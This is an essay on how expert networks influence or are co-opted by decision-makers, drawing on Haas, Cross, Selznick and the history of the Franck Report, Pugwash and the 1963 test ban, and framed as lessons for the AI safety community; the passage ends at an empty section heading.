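# Expert networks that influenced decision-makers, and what they teach AI safety

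## What an epistemic community is and how it can influence or be co-opted

An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging what counts as knowledge, and a policy aim. Political scientists use the concept to explain how unelected specialists can shape what governments do, mainly on problems that officials understand poorly, such as averting nuclear war or cleaning up a sea that many states share. They also describe the reverse, in which officials choose a policy first and then bring in experts to justify it.

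*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Mai'a Cross, 2013) traces the idea to Ludwik Fleck, who wrote in 1935 about the "thought collective", a group with a common style of thinking. The sociologist Burkart Holzner first used the term "epistemic community" in 1968. Ernst Haas brought it into the study of international relations, and his son Peter Haas gave it its standard form in 1992, in a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. The issue's case studies included whaling, food aid, banking regulation and trade in services.

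The AI safety community is a more recent group of experts with a policy aim. It includes researchers, evaluators and advocates, inside and outside companies, who work to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of what they want depends on the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several labs have published frontier safety policies, which tie specified model capabilities to required safeguards, and some let third-party evaluators such as METR test their models or examine their safety practices. The decision-makers are often company leaders, who may also employ the experts, fund their work or control their access to the models. Cross argues that epistemic communities try to persuade powerful non-state actors as well as governments, so the concept can include experts who seek to influence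 companies. Whether the AI safety community is united enough to qualify is an open question.

### Haas's definition

The standard definition comes from Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened the special issue. An epistemic community, he wrote, is a network of professionals with recognised competence in a particular domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy there. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

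1. Normative and principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act at all.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they work out how a given policy would lead to a given result.
3. Notions of validity, meaning criteria that the members themselves agree on for weighing and accepting evidence.
4. A common policy enterprise: a set of practices directed at the problem, presumably because the members think human welfare will be better for it.

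Economists and engineers, as well as natural scientists, can form an epistemic community if society values their knowledge enough, and Cross would add diplomats, generals and clergy. Their consensus can also be wrong. Haas is interested in its political influence, and he says plainly that communities which supply agreed knowledge do not necessarily generate truth. The arms controllers Emanuel Adler studied, for instance, had no way to test their scenarios of nuclear war. *Epistemic Communities* (Claire Dunlop, 2011), drawing on the work of Jeremy Youde, describes how two rival networks in South Africa offered the government incompatible accounts of AIDS and radically different policies.

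Haas separates epistemic communities from other political actors by asking which kinds of belief the members hold in common.

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared principled beliefs** | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| **No shared principled beliefs** | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, bureaucratic agencies and coalitions |

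Members of a profession share methods but have no common goal. Economists as a whole are a profession, while a circle of Keynesians who work together on a concrete set of projects may be an epistemic community. Interest groups have a common goal but no commitment to a causal theory. Haas distinguishes them from epistemic communities by how they would respond if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would carry on. Cross describes advocacy networks as resting on shared ideals. Campaigners for a free Tibet, for example, act on a moral imperative, and they may seek advice from a community of human rights lawyers without belonging to it. In international whaling, the cetologists, who studied whales, formed the epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest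 group, and the environmentalists were a lobbying coalition organised around the issue.

The withdrawal test is good in principle but hard to use, because few groups face an anomaly so clear that everyone can see how they respond. Scholars have mostly not used any test. Dunlop found 638 works that cite Haas's essay, across 54 disciplines, and reported that scholars still rarely identify a community by its four shared beliefs. Most use "epistemic community" as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice.

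### From uncertainty to institutions

Haas's causal story has three steps: uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

An epistemic community's influence starts with decision-makers who have to choose without adequate information about their situation, or without the general knowledge needed to judge where each option leads. For Haas, this uncertainty arises because a state's success depends on what other states choose, and because nobody can fully estimate the many consequences of an action. Officials do not always notice how little they understand, and often look for help only after a crisis or a shock breaks their habits. Sometimes the experts cause the shock themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the news.

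Uncertainty matters in this account because it weakens the usual explanations of political behaviour. If leaders cannot tell who their allies on an issue are, or which position will help them keep power, they cannot decide by self-interest. Established procedures may not help either. The way someone else describes the problem can then influence what leaders decide.

In the interpretation step, experts give officials the information they need. Haas describes it as a picture of a social or physical process, its links with other processes, and the likely results of acting on it. This differs from raw data and from guesses at another government's intentions. A specialist can use such a picture to influence policy in two ways: by telling a government directly where its interest lies, or by setting out the features of the problem from which the government works out its interest for itself. Experts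 also shorten the list of options from which ministers choose when they declare an option unworkable on causal grounds.

The last step is institutionalisation, which here means fixing the experts' proposal in a treaty, rule, budget or permanent body so that it outlasts the people who made it. Community members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, and officials delegate responsibility to them. Haas expects cooperation that has become routine in this way to continue even after the powerful states that once pushed for it can no longer enforce it.

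Haas acknowledges that experts' influence is not always this straightforward. Decision-makers may want information that will legitimate a policy they already favour for political reasons. The experts' role may then shrink to working out details, predicting where interests will clash, and building support. If the policy goes wrong, the politicians can point to the advice and spread the blame. They may also ask for more data to justify waiting until the problem becomes someone else's. But Haas adds that experts whom officials bring in for political reasons sometimes impose their own views and move policy towards goals the officials never intended.

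Adler and Haas, in the conclusion to the same special issue, put the process on a longer timeline with four stages:

- In policy innovation, experts frame the issue, define what is at stake and propose standards.
- In diffusion, the ideas travel to other experts and other governments through conferences, journals and joint research.
- In selection, decision-makers adopt some of the ideas and drop others, and domestic politics has most of its say.
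- Persistence is the length of time for which an adopted idea goes on governing policy.

It is useful to keep the stages apart because a network may do well at one and badly at another. William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis studied specialists in services such as banking and telecommunications, before governments talked of services as something that could be traded. As Cross summarises the case, the specialists persuaded governments to bring services into the world trade talks, and then their influence faded. They had succeeded at innovation, but others made the decisions that followed. A policy can also persist for reasons that have little to do with whether anyone still believes in it. Haas mentions that Norway's oil ministry in the 1970s applied to offshore rigs the safety regulations it had earlier written for oil tankers.

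### The Mediterranean

Haas developed the argument by studying pollution in the Mediterranean. In the mid-1970s the coastal states negotiated the Mediterranean Action Plan, a regional agreement under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Haas's *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989) argues that the plan worked by empowering a group of experts, who then redirected their own governments towards new objectives, rather than by binding governments that would prefer to pollute, as one would expect. Acting together across borders, the experts brought national policies closer to one another.

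Mediterranean governments knew that the sea was getting dirtier, but a coastal state could not tell how much of the damage came from its own shore or what its neighbours would do. By Dunlop's account, an epistemic community with an ecological view, which had formed around UNEP, persuaded decision-makers in several countries to accept a common understanding of the problem and a new set of environmental standards. Haas notes that scientists outside the core of this community also took part, sharing some of its causal beliefs and policy concerns but not all of its values. In his work, Algeria and Egypt came to support the plan and strengthen controls at home after specialists who held the ecological view gained posts in their environmental administrations. Both did so even though poor and industrialising states had reason to see pollution control as a luxury of the rich. Where such specialists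 had no comparable positions, governments were slower to change domestic policy, although they had joined the same agreement.

This comparison is the strongest part of the study. All the coastal states had the same sea and the same treaty, so neither can explain why some did more than others, but the presence of experts in the administration can. However, a government that already favoured environmental policy would also be more likely to hire ecologists, in which case the appointments would be a result of the change rather than its cause. A ministry may also want an international programme simply for the laboratories, equipment and money it brings. And Haas explains changes in state policy, which do not in themselves show that the sea became cleaner.

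### When experts carry weight

Building on an earlier summary by Anthony Zito, Cross lists the conditions that later scholars identified as helping such networks succeed. Experts are more likely to persuade when an issue is new or complex, or when decision-makers are unhappy with past policy. They need access to all the top people whose agreement counts, and it helps if they can anticipate what other players want. They do better when they try to influence the terms of the early debate rather than the final decision, and better in the technical phase of policy-making than when they try to alter broad political beliefs. It also helps if their rivals are weak or divided, if they have high professional standing and respected quantitative data, and if the issue concerns the natural world, where cause and effect are easier to agree on than in society. Their aims should also be compatible with the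 norms of the institution they hope to influence.

If experts succeed mostly when the institution can accept their request without much disruption, as that last condition suggests, then their successes may partly reflect how modest their requests were. The list also pools findings from separate studies, many of them of a single case, without weighting the conditions, so it can't be used to estimate the chances of a network with superb data and no access.

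Cross also proposes that internal cohesion makes a community more persuasive, and that cohesion comes from professionalism. She suggests gauging professionalism by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, which professional norms they share, and whether they have a common culture. Her example is the senior officers who represent their countries at the European Union. If a government gives one of them a firm instruction that would break an existing consensus, the officer will often skip the meeting and send a deputy to read the instruction out. However, this account comes largely from interviews with such officers, who work in institutions that governments built to produce consensus. Cross presents the link between cohesion and influence as a hypothesis for others to test.

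Cross also disagrees with Haas about uncertainty. She sees it as the normal condition of international politics, so it cannot explain why experts prevail at one moment and not at another. A crisis makes decision-makers more likely to consult experts, but not more likely to follow their advice. A network that wants to be consulted in a crisis may have to establish itself well beforehand.

### Three objections

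Many scholars of international relations would answer that power and interests set the limits and experts fill in the details. Ronald Krebs, whom Cross quotes, accepts that specialists may dominate technical questions such as the effects of pollution, but doubts that leaders learn about the basic issues of world politics from them. Cross replies that many experts already work inside government, where access is no problem. That is true, but it answers only the part of the objection about access. Haas himself conceded that although networks of experts influence the form that policy takes, how far state behaviour reflects their preferences "remains strongly conditioned by the distribution of power internationally". He drew this partly from John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War, where experts could agree only in areas removed from politics. This concession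 narrows the theory to the choices that power leaves open, which makes it more believable.

It is also hard to tell influence from coincidence. A government may do what experts recommended for other reasons, even if the experts' memoirs connect the two. Haas proposed a laborious method: identify the community's members, establish their beliefs from early publications and testimony, trace what they did and whom they reached, and look for credible alternatives that were dropped because of them. The researcher should then compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and policy before and after its involvement. Dunlop still considers this tracing the best method available, and calls counterfactual analysis valuable but underused. Her research on growth hormones in cattle shows why the problem persists. Expert communities in the European Union and the United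 States interpreted the same scientific evidence differently, and each side's policy relied on its own experts. When every government has experts who agree with it, it is hard to show that the experts influenced its decisions.

The choice of cases also limits what this literature can show. Dunlop calls Haas's cases "extreme examples" that display the most experts can achieve; elsewhere their influence is usually indirect. Zito admitted that he有 deliberately picked an easy test when he studied European acid-rain policy. A set of successes can show that expert influence is possible, but not how often it happens or which features of the successful networks mattered, since the failed ones may have had the same features.

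### Co-optation

The classic account of how an organisation absorbs outsiders is Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), which is older than any of this work. Selznick, an American sociologist, studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that Congress set up in 1933 to build dams, generate power and develop a poor region of the South. He defined co-optation as the process by which an organisation takes new elements into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence.

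The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) had powerful potential enemies in the valley, and it dealt with them through a doctrine of working with local institutions. It handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, whose extension services had close ties to the Farm Bureau, an organisation that mainly represented better-off farmers. This won the TVA local support, but it also led the TVA's own agricultural staff to defend the colleges' interests from within. As a result, the TVA gave up its policy of keeping a wide belt of public land around its reservoirs, and it sided against other federal agencies that worked for poorer farmers and for soil conservation.

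Selznick drew from this a distinction that later uses of the word tend to blur. In informal co-optation, an organisation gives real power to outsiders strong enough to threaten it, usually without announcing it. The colleges in the valley were outsiders, and they got most of what they wanted. In formal co-optation, an organisation gives people visible positions to look legitimate or to make its work easier, and shares responsibility with them while keeping the power. Advisers and critics have most to fear from the formal kind, so "co-optation" here means absorbing them into an organisation's work in a way that protects the organisation more than it changes it.

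Decision-makers can co-opt an expert community from the start, because they sometimes create it. Dunlop distinguishes communities that evolve on their own in the research world from "governmental" ones, whose members officials select to justify a decision already taken or to calm an emotive issue. Her examples of the second kind include the Delors Committee, a group of monetary experts who worked out how to achieve the single currency that European leaders wanted.

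### How to judge a case

Experts had counterfactual influence if the decision-maker would have acted differently without them. Testing this starts with finding out what the decision-maker wanted beforehand. For example, Cross and Dunlop give different accounts of the postwar economists Ikenberry described. Cross presents them as experts who persuaded the British and American governments of their goals before the Bretton Woods agreement, which set up the postwar monetary system. Dunlop presents them as a group that decision-makers assembled to help them move away from unregulated free trade. Only evidence of the governments' earlier intentions can show which account is right.

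The next question is how the idea reached the decision-maker. A memorandum, an appointment, a committee seat or a private conversation leaves some trace. If nobody can find a route, a match between the experts' proposal and the eventual policy is weak evidence that the experts influenced it. The question after that is what else could explain the policy. A fall in the cost of compliance, pressure from voters, a rival's move or a change of leader may each have been enough to produce it without any experts.

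Identifying co-optation calls for different questions: who set the agenda, who controlled the money and access, and whose position moved. Dunlop's distinction between means and ends helps with the first, because experts may be completely free to choose how to reach a goal but have no say in the goal itself. The second matters because advisers who depend on an organisation for salaries, data or entry to the building can lose all of these by pressing too hard, even if nobody threatens them. On the third, the TVA moved towards the colleges' position. If the colleges had instead given up their demands in return for nominal recognition, the formal arrangement might have looked much the same.

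The answers can also change during a case. In her study of the hormone dispute, Dunlop found that European Commission officials at first dealt with their experts in a calculating way. She found that socialisation, in which prolonged contact changes what people take to be true and proper, later explained the officials' behaviour better. A researcher who looked only at the first years would have seen only officials using experts.

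## Nuclear scientists from 1945 to the 1963 test ban

The physicists who built the atomic bomb were among the first scientists to organise in the hope of influencing decisions about nuclear weapons. They lost two early arguments with the American government, the first from a laboratory far from Washington and the second as its official advisers. Some later helped to run the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met in private from 1957. Supporters credit the conferences with contributing to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground.

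### Two refusals

In June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American bomb project, wrote a report on the political consequences of the new weapon. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard and Eugene Rabinowitch. The Franck Report opposed a surprise attack on Japan. The group reasoned that the United States could not keep the science of the bomb secret for long, so its safety would soon depend on an international agreement. They expected other countries to be slow to trust a government that had used such a weapon without warning. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of observers from other countries.

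Franck and his colleagues had very little access to decision-makers. Franck took their report to Washington and left it with an assistant to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago work, attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives the bomb might save. By then Stimson's advisers on the bomb, the Interim Committee, had already recommended using it on Japan without warning. Four senior physicists who advised the committee, including Compton, considered a demonstration and replied on 16 June that they could think of none likely to end the war. There is no good evidence that President Truman ever saw Franck's report.

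The report came late and was handled by people who disagreed with it. It also addressed the danger of an arms race after the war, when Stimson's advisers were focused on finishing the war. Those advisers had their own scientists, of higher standing than Franck's group, who told them there was no good alternative to the plan they favoured.

The General Advisory Committee, the official panel of scientific advisers to the Atomic Energy Commission, had the access that Franck lacked. The commission was the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, chaired the committee. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether the United States should respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. All eight members who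 attended the meeting that October advised against it. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but they objected mainly because a bomb with no upper limit on its power would serve mostly to kill civilians. Six said the United States should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the government to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build it.

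Most of the commissioners agreed with the committee, but Truman rejected its advice on 31 January 1950. He met for a few minutes with the three officials he had asked to review the matter, and asked whether the Russians could build the weapon. They said yes, and that was enough for him. Other physicists, notably Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, and the military chiefs and influential members of Congress also supported it. Secrecy prevented Oppenheimer's committee from seeking public support. In 1954 the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

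In 1945 and 1950 the decision-makers were confident that they knew their interests, so they lacked the uncertainty that Haas's theory assumes. Good access allowed the General Advisory Committee to persuade the agency it advised, but not the president, who thought the Soviet threat had already settled the question.

### How Pugwash began

The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In March 1954 a much larger American test, code-named Bravo, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, the debris that a nuclear explosion scatters through the air. One man died and several others fell seriously ill.

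*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes how the philosopher Bertrand Russell responded. On 9 July 1955, he read out a statement in London that he had signed with ten scientists, including Albert Einstein. The Russell-Einstein Manifesto, as it became known, called on governments to settle their disputes peacefully and on scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Russell and a small group that included Joseph Rotblat, a physicist based in Britain, planned to hold such a meeting in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 made travel too uncertain. The meeting took place instead in July 1957 in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia, at the lodge of Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist who paid for everything.

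The official count for the first Pugwash meeting is twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including four from the Soviet Union. Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist, also attended, but he and the organisers agreed to leave him out of the count so that the meeting would look closer to the political centre. The twenty-two counted as scientists included a lawyer and a psychiatrist. So the organisers took care from the start to present Pugwash as a gathering of neutral natural scientists.

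A Continuing Committee of five, with members from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, took charge that December. It chose the participants, who could attend only by invitation and came as individuals, not as delegates of their countries. The committee kept journalists out, and nobody could attribute a remark to its speaker, but the committee circulated the proceedings to past participants and heads of government. The organisers called this policy "private but not secret". The conferences lasted several days, with picnics, concerts and walks, so that people could talk away from the table. The format became a model for Track II diplomacy, meaning unofficial policy talks between people from rival states who do not represent their governments. Organisers of talks on AI between China and the West later borrowed it.

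The founders held that scientists share a common language and can put national loyalties aside for the sake of discussion. Kraft and Sachse call these claims useful myths. Participants often argued along national lines, especially during crises, and the leaders knew they would. But the claims gave scientists a reason to come and keep coming, and governments a reason to take the meetings seriously.

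The committee began with the goals of influencing governments, opening a channel between scientists, and educating the public. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020) shows how quickly these goals shifted. By 1959 Rabinowitch, now the leading American on the committee, wanted Pugwash above all to carry messages between governments. He wrote to Rotblat that Pugwash needed the trust of the establishment on each side to do this. He hoped to invite people such as Amrom Katz, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the American military. He thought the private meetings could do without outspoken campaigners such as the chemist Linus Pauling.

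### Money and political control

Within days of the manifesto, Eaton had offered to pay for a conference if it was held at Pugwash. Russell's circle turned him down because of the condition, then came back to him when the Indian plan collapsed. They insisted that he keep the conference separate from his other activities. He alone funded the first two conferences, in 1957 and 1958. Public money covered most of the cost of the third, in Austria, but the organisers still had to pay for the Americans' travel, and Eaton gave $10,000 of the $24,000 they raised. His assistant, Betty Royon, and her staff typed papers through the night and produced the proceedings. The organisers held a meeting without him at Baden, near Vienna, in 1959. Rotblat found that it suffered from poor organisation, and they went back to Eaton's lodge that August.

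Eaton did not tell the scientists what to discuss, but he spoke about the conferences as if they were his own. He also held other meetings at Pugwash, and the press often confused the two series. On television in 1958 he compared the FBI's surveillance to the Gestapo's. In September 1959 he urged the committee to endorse a new disarmament proposal from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. Rabinowitch refused, arguing that the conferences would be worthless if they seemed to favour one side. In 1960 Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize from the Soviet Union. That September a news agency quoted him as saying that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The three American members of the committee then announced in a published letter that Eaton could no longer sponsor the conferences and could attend only as a guest.

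The scientists broke with Eaton partly to protect their independence from a donor and partly to make Pugwash acceptable to a more powerful patron, the US government. The Soviet members saw little harm in Eaton, but the Americans thought he was hurting Pugwash because his reputation put off American foundations and the government advisers they wanted to recruit. Sachse reports that Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who later became President Kennedy's science adviser, told the committee that September that Americans had been working for two years to win their government's support for Pugwash and now seemed close to getting it.

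Soviet participants had even less freedom. They attended with the permission of their political leaders, and sometimes at their request. Vladimir Pavlichenko, a translator from the KGB, the Soviet security service, accompanied them, and in June 1960 the committee agreed that he should take over Royon's secretarial work. Of the scientists who received a questionnaire on the future of the conferences, 83% of those in the Soviet Union replied, compared with 20% of those in Western countries. Most of the Soviet respondents wanted large public meetings, as their leaders did, while most Western ones preferred small working groups. The Soviet Academy of Sciences had organised the survey in the Soviet Union, so the Soviet figures probably reflect official policy more than private opinion. But the Soviet scientists' dependence on their government was also useful. Aleksandr Topchiev and Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn,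 the Soviet members of the committee, belonged to the scientific and political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin, so they were much better placed than Rotblat or Rabinowitch to deliver a proposal to a government.

In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), the historian John Krige notes that China's government also controlled its delegation and used it to pursue state interests. He adds that other participants had national strategies too. In the same forum, Matthew Evangelista, who worked in the Soviet archives, writes that members of the American delegation at times kept in close touch with the White House, which made them more credible to their foreign counterparts. He writes that the State Department, however, restricted them, and in the early 1960s forbade advisers to the government's new disarmament agency from pursuing separate contacts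 with Soviet scientists under the Pugwash name.

In May 1961 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published a staff analysis that portrayed the Pugwash conferences as a tool of communist propaganda. It gave twelve pages to Eaton and accused Russell of setting an anti-American tone. The analysis might have done more damage a few years earlier, but by 1961 Kennedy was in office and senior scientific advisers to his administration had taken part in Pugwash. According to Boyd (2022), an archivist at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the Academy began leading American participation that same year.

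The committee had planned to meet in Moscow in April 1960, when a test ban seemed closer than ever. It wanted to be seen as respectable, so it postponed the meeting because too few Americans with good government connections had accepted. Sachse suggests that the scientists might otherwise have helped clear up technical disagreements before the May 1960 summit, which collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. The committee then postponed the conference again until after the American election, because scientists feared attacks at home if they travelled to Moscow during the campaign.

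It is harder to say whether governments had co-opted Pugwash. No government gave the scientists an official role, and they kept talking when official talks stalled. But the scientists changed their position more than governments did. The manifesto had demanded an end to war. By the 1960s, according to Akira Kurosaki's research on Japan, the American and Soviet participants took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, and Japanese scientists, who wanted to abolish the weapons, dissented. Evangelista qualifies this account by pointing out that the Soviet participants did not accept the logic of deterrence at first and the Americans had to work to persuade them. That effort later mattered for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In the early 1960s the committee also came to regard Russell, Pauling and Szilard as troublesome, and all three became less involved.

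### The problem of underground tests

A complete ban was difficult, which helps explain what the scientists proposed in 1962. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace the technical dispute from the summer of 1958, when Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a comprehensive test ban treaty. The governments arranged this conference, which was separate from Pugwash.

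The experts had few worries about detecting tests in the air or under water, which give off sound waves, radio waves or radioactive debris that instruments can pick up at a distance. The debris from a deep underground test stays buried, and only seismic waves reach distant instruments. Earthquakes produce seismic waves too, and the experts knew of one way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at each distant station should first move upwards. In an earthquake some of the rock moves the other way, and at some stations the ground first moves down. This method works only if enough stations record the first movement clearly, and the waves from a small event may be too faint.

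The experts also had almost no data on underground explosions. By then the United States had carried out only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the Rainier test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT). The Atomic Energy Commission announced that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected it. When scientists protested, the Commission raised that limit to 3,700 kilometres.

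Each side proposed a monitoring network that suited what it wanted from a treaty. The Soviet experts suggested 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his proposal. The remaining 10% would still look suspicious, and someone would have to visit the site to find out what had happened. Estimates of the number of such events ranged from 20 a year on the Soviet side to 100 on the American side. The Western experts wanted every one inspected, while the Soviet experts wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

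Richards and Zavales point out that seismologists can estimate how many explosions a network would miss, but that whether the number is acceptable is a political judgement. Governments kept asking the scientists to make that judgement. Teller and other opponents of a ban could then attack the scientists' answers as politics. They also complained that the experts had ignored deliberate cheating.

### The black boxes

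In September 1962, at the tenth Pugwash conference, in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed narrowing the gap with sealed, automatic seismic stations, which people soon called "black boxes". In March 1963 the Federation of American Scientists, a group that atomic scientists had founded after the war, described the plan as it then stood. The parties would install unmanned stations with sealed recording equipment in the main earthquake zones, under some international arrangement for governing the instruments and the collection of their data.

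The design dealt with an objection from each side. At Geneva the Western experts had pointed out that a technician could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations with Soviet crews. The Soviet government feared that foreign crews would spy. A sealed box needed no resident crew, and nobody could tamper with it unnoticed. However, if the first movement it recorded was too faint to read, only an inspection could identify the event.

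The proposal reached the top of the Soviet government within about three months. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering three automatic stations on Soviet territory and two or three inspections a year. This was an important change, because the Soviet Union had withdrawn its agreement to any inspections in November 1961, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev wrote that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet official that a few inspections would be enough. Kennedy replied on 28 December that Dean remembered mentioning only a figure between eight and ten, and that this was already a concession from the earlier American demand for twelve to twenty.

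This sequence is some of the best evidence that Pugwash influenced a government. A joint group made the proposal, the group had a route to the Kremlin, and the proposal soon appeared in an official offer. But the idea was not entirely new, because in 1959 an American government panel had suggested adding unmanned stations to the Geneva network. The Soviet Union had also proposed Khrushchev's number of inspections, three a year, in August 1960. Pugwash's most plausible contribution was a version of the stations that Soviet scientists had endorsed in public, which made it easier for their government to adopt.

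### Why the ban was only partial

The two sides moved closer but did not agree. Washington treated the boxes as a useful supplement to inspections, not a replacement. In February 1963 it was asking for eight inspections a year along with some boxes. The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists at Harvard Back JFK's Policy* reported that eight professors at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supported the plan. By March the American figure was seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, and the Soviet figure was still three.

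The science could not justify either three or seven inspections a year. If inspectors had chosen at random from the Soviet estimate of 20 suspicious events a year, a single hidden test would have had a 15% chance of being inspected with three inspections and a 35% chance with seven. On the American estimate of 100 events, the chances would have been 3% and 7%, so the disagreement over the number of events mattered more than the disagreement over the number of inspections. In practice, inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events, and a country that tested repeatedly would have run a growing risk, so the actual deterrent would have been stronger. But nobody could calculate from these figures how many inspections would make a treaty safe.

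Each leader had domestic reasons not to compromise. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate's votes. Khrushchev faced officials who regarded inspection as espionage, and he had accepted three visits because he thought that would satisfy Washington. In April 1963 he complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor acting as a private go-between, that the Americans had made him look foolish by then asking for more.

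A partial ban, which left out underground tests, avoided the dispute over inspection. Each side could detect tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no foreign inspectors or automatic seismic stations. In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept such a ban, and American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the treaty in Moscow that month. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

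Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries in the thirty years after the 1963 treaty, and conclude that the treaty did not constrain the development of nuclear weapons, at least by the superpowers. They also find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. The network that the Geneva experts recommended in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than that, but nobody built it.

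### What brought the treaty about

Some scholars give Pugwash a large share of the credit. Kraft and Sachse cite Kai-Henrik Barth, who wrote in 2006 that the conferences generated ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially in the 1963 treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Pugwash (1964) itself said in a newsletter that there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a Soviet proposal for each side to keep a minimum deterrent during disarmament. It cited the close match between ideas at its conferences and at the official talks in Geneva. This is weak evidence, since many of the same people and arguments were circulating in both places.

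The black boxes, Pugwash's best-known idea, are a stronger case because records show how the idea passed from the scientists to a government. But the 1963 treaty, the success people usually credit to Pugwash, neither included nor needed them. The scientists' most traceable contribution was to the failed effort to reach a comprehensive ban.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a more likely explanation for why the leaders wanted an agreement. On 28 October, as the crisis ended, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that they should give priority to a test ban, and Khrushchev offered inspections within two months. But the crisis did not resolve the argument over inspections, which went on into the summer of 1963, and it cannot explain why the Soviet Union and the West had come close to a ban in the spring of 1960. It probably made both men more willing to accept whatever agreement they could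 reach.

Public alarm over fallout explains the shape of the treaty better than anything else. The governments banned the tests that spread radioactive debris around the world but still allowed underground tests. Gerald Johnson, who ran nuclear tests for the Livermore laboratory, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would carry fallout away safely, and said that such concerns had stimulated the development of underground testing. Because the weapons laboratories could test underground by 1963, a ban on other tests restricted their work much less than it would have in 1955.

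This explanation still gives scientists a role, because they had helped to cause the alarm. Physicians and biologists warned of genetic damage, and Pauling predicted that continued testing would kill many people through cancer. Teller replied that smoking shortened lives far more. Pauling influenced governments by frightening the public, the kind of activity that Rabinowitch thought would lose Pugwash the trust of officials. The campaigners may have had more effect than the discreet advisers on the treaty that governments actually signed.

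Official negotiators wrote the treaty and did most of the long work of negotiating it. The three powers had held 353 meetings in Geneva by January 1962. In February 1960 the United States had offered a treaty that would begin by stopping atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union had refused. A partial ban was therefore an option more than two years before the London conference. Governments also had their own scientists. Eisenhower had created a science advisory committee in 1957, and in July 1962, several weeks before the black-box proposal, Kennedy was asking advisers to study new seismic results from a government research programme. Without Pugwash, the leaders would still have had the option they eventually chose and advisers to explain it to them.

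Pugwash may still have influenced policy indirectly. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) think it arguably changed the climate of opinion in which officials made policy, and may have changed states' policies too. The conferences gave men such as Wiesner regular contact with Soviet scientists before and during their time in government, and it is reasonable to think this helped each side understand the other's proposals. But Pugwash was not the only unofficial channel. Sachse points to Allen Pietrobon's research on Cousins's part in the 1963 breakthrough. Historians also have trouble testing whether Pugwash had this influence, because the scientists promised not to attribute one another's remarks and many government papers on nuclear weapons are still classified.

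## Missile defence and nuclear testing, 1964 to 1988

Historians have a better chance of testing whether Pugwash influenced a government in the case of missile defence, because they know roughly when a leading Soviet scientist changed his mind and which Americans had been arguing with him. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union began to deploy anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), rockets designed to destroy incoming nuclear warheads, around Moscow. American scientists thought that such defences made nuclear war more likely, and they made this argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which barred each from defending its whole territory. Soviet and American scientists worked together again in the 1980s, mainly on nuclear testing, with the help of a physicist who advised the Soviet leader.

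### How a defence can make war more likely

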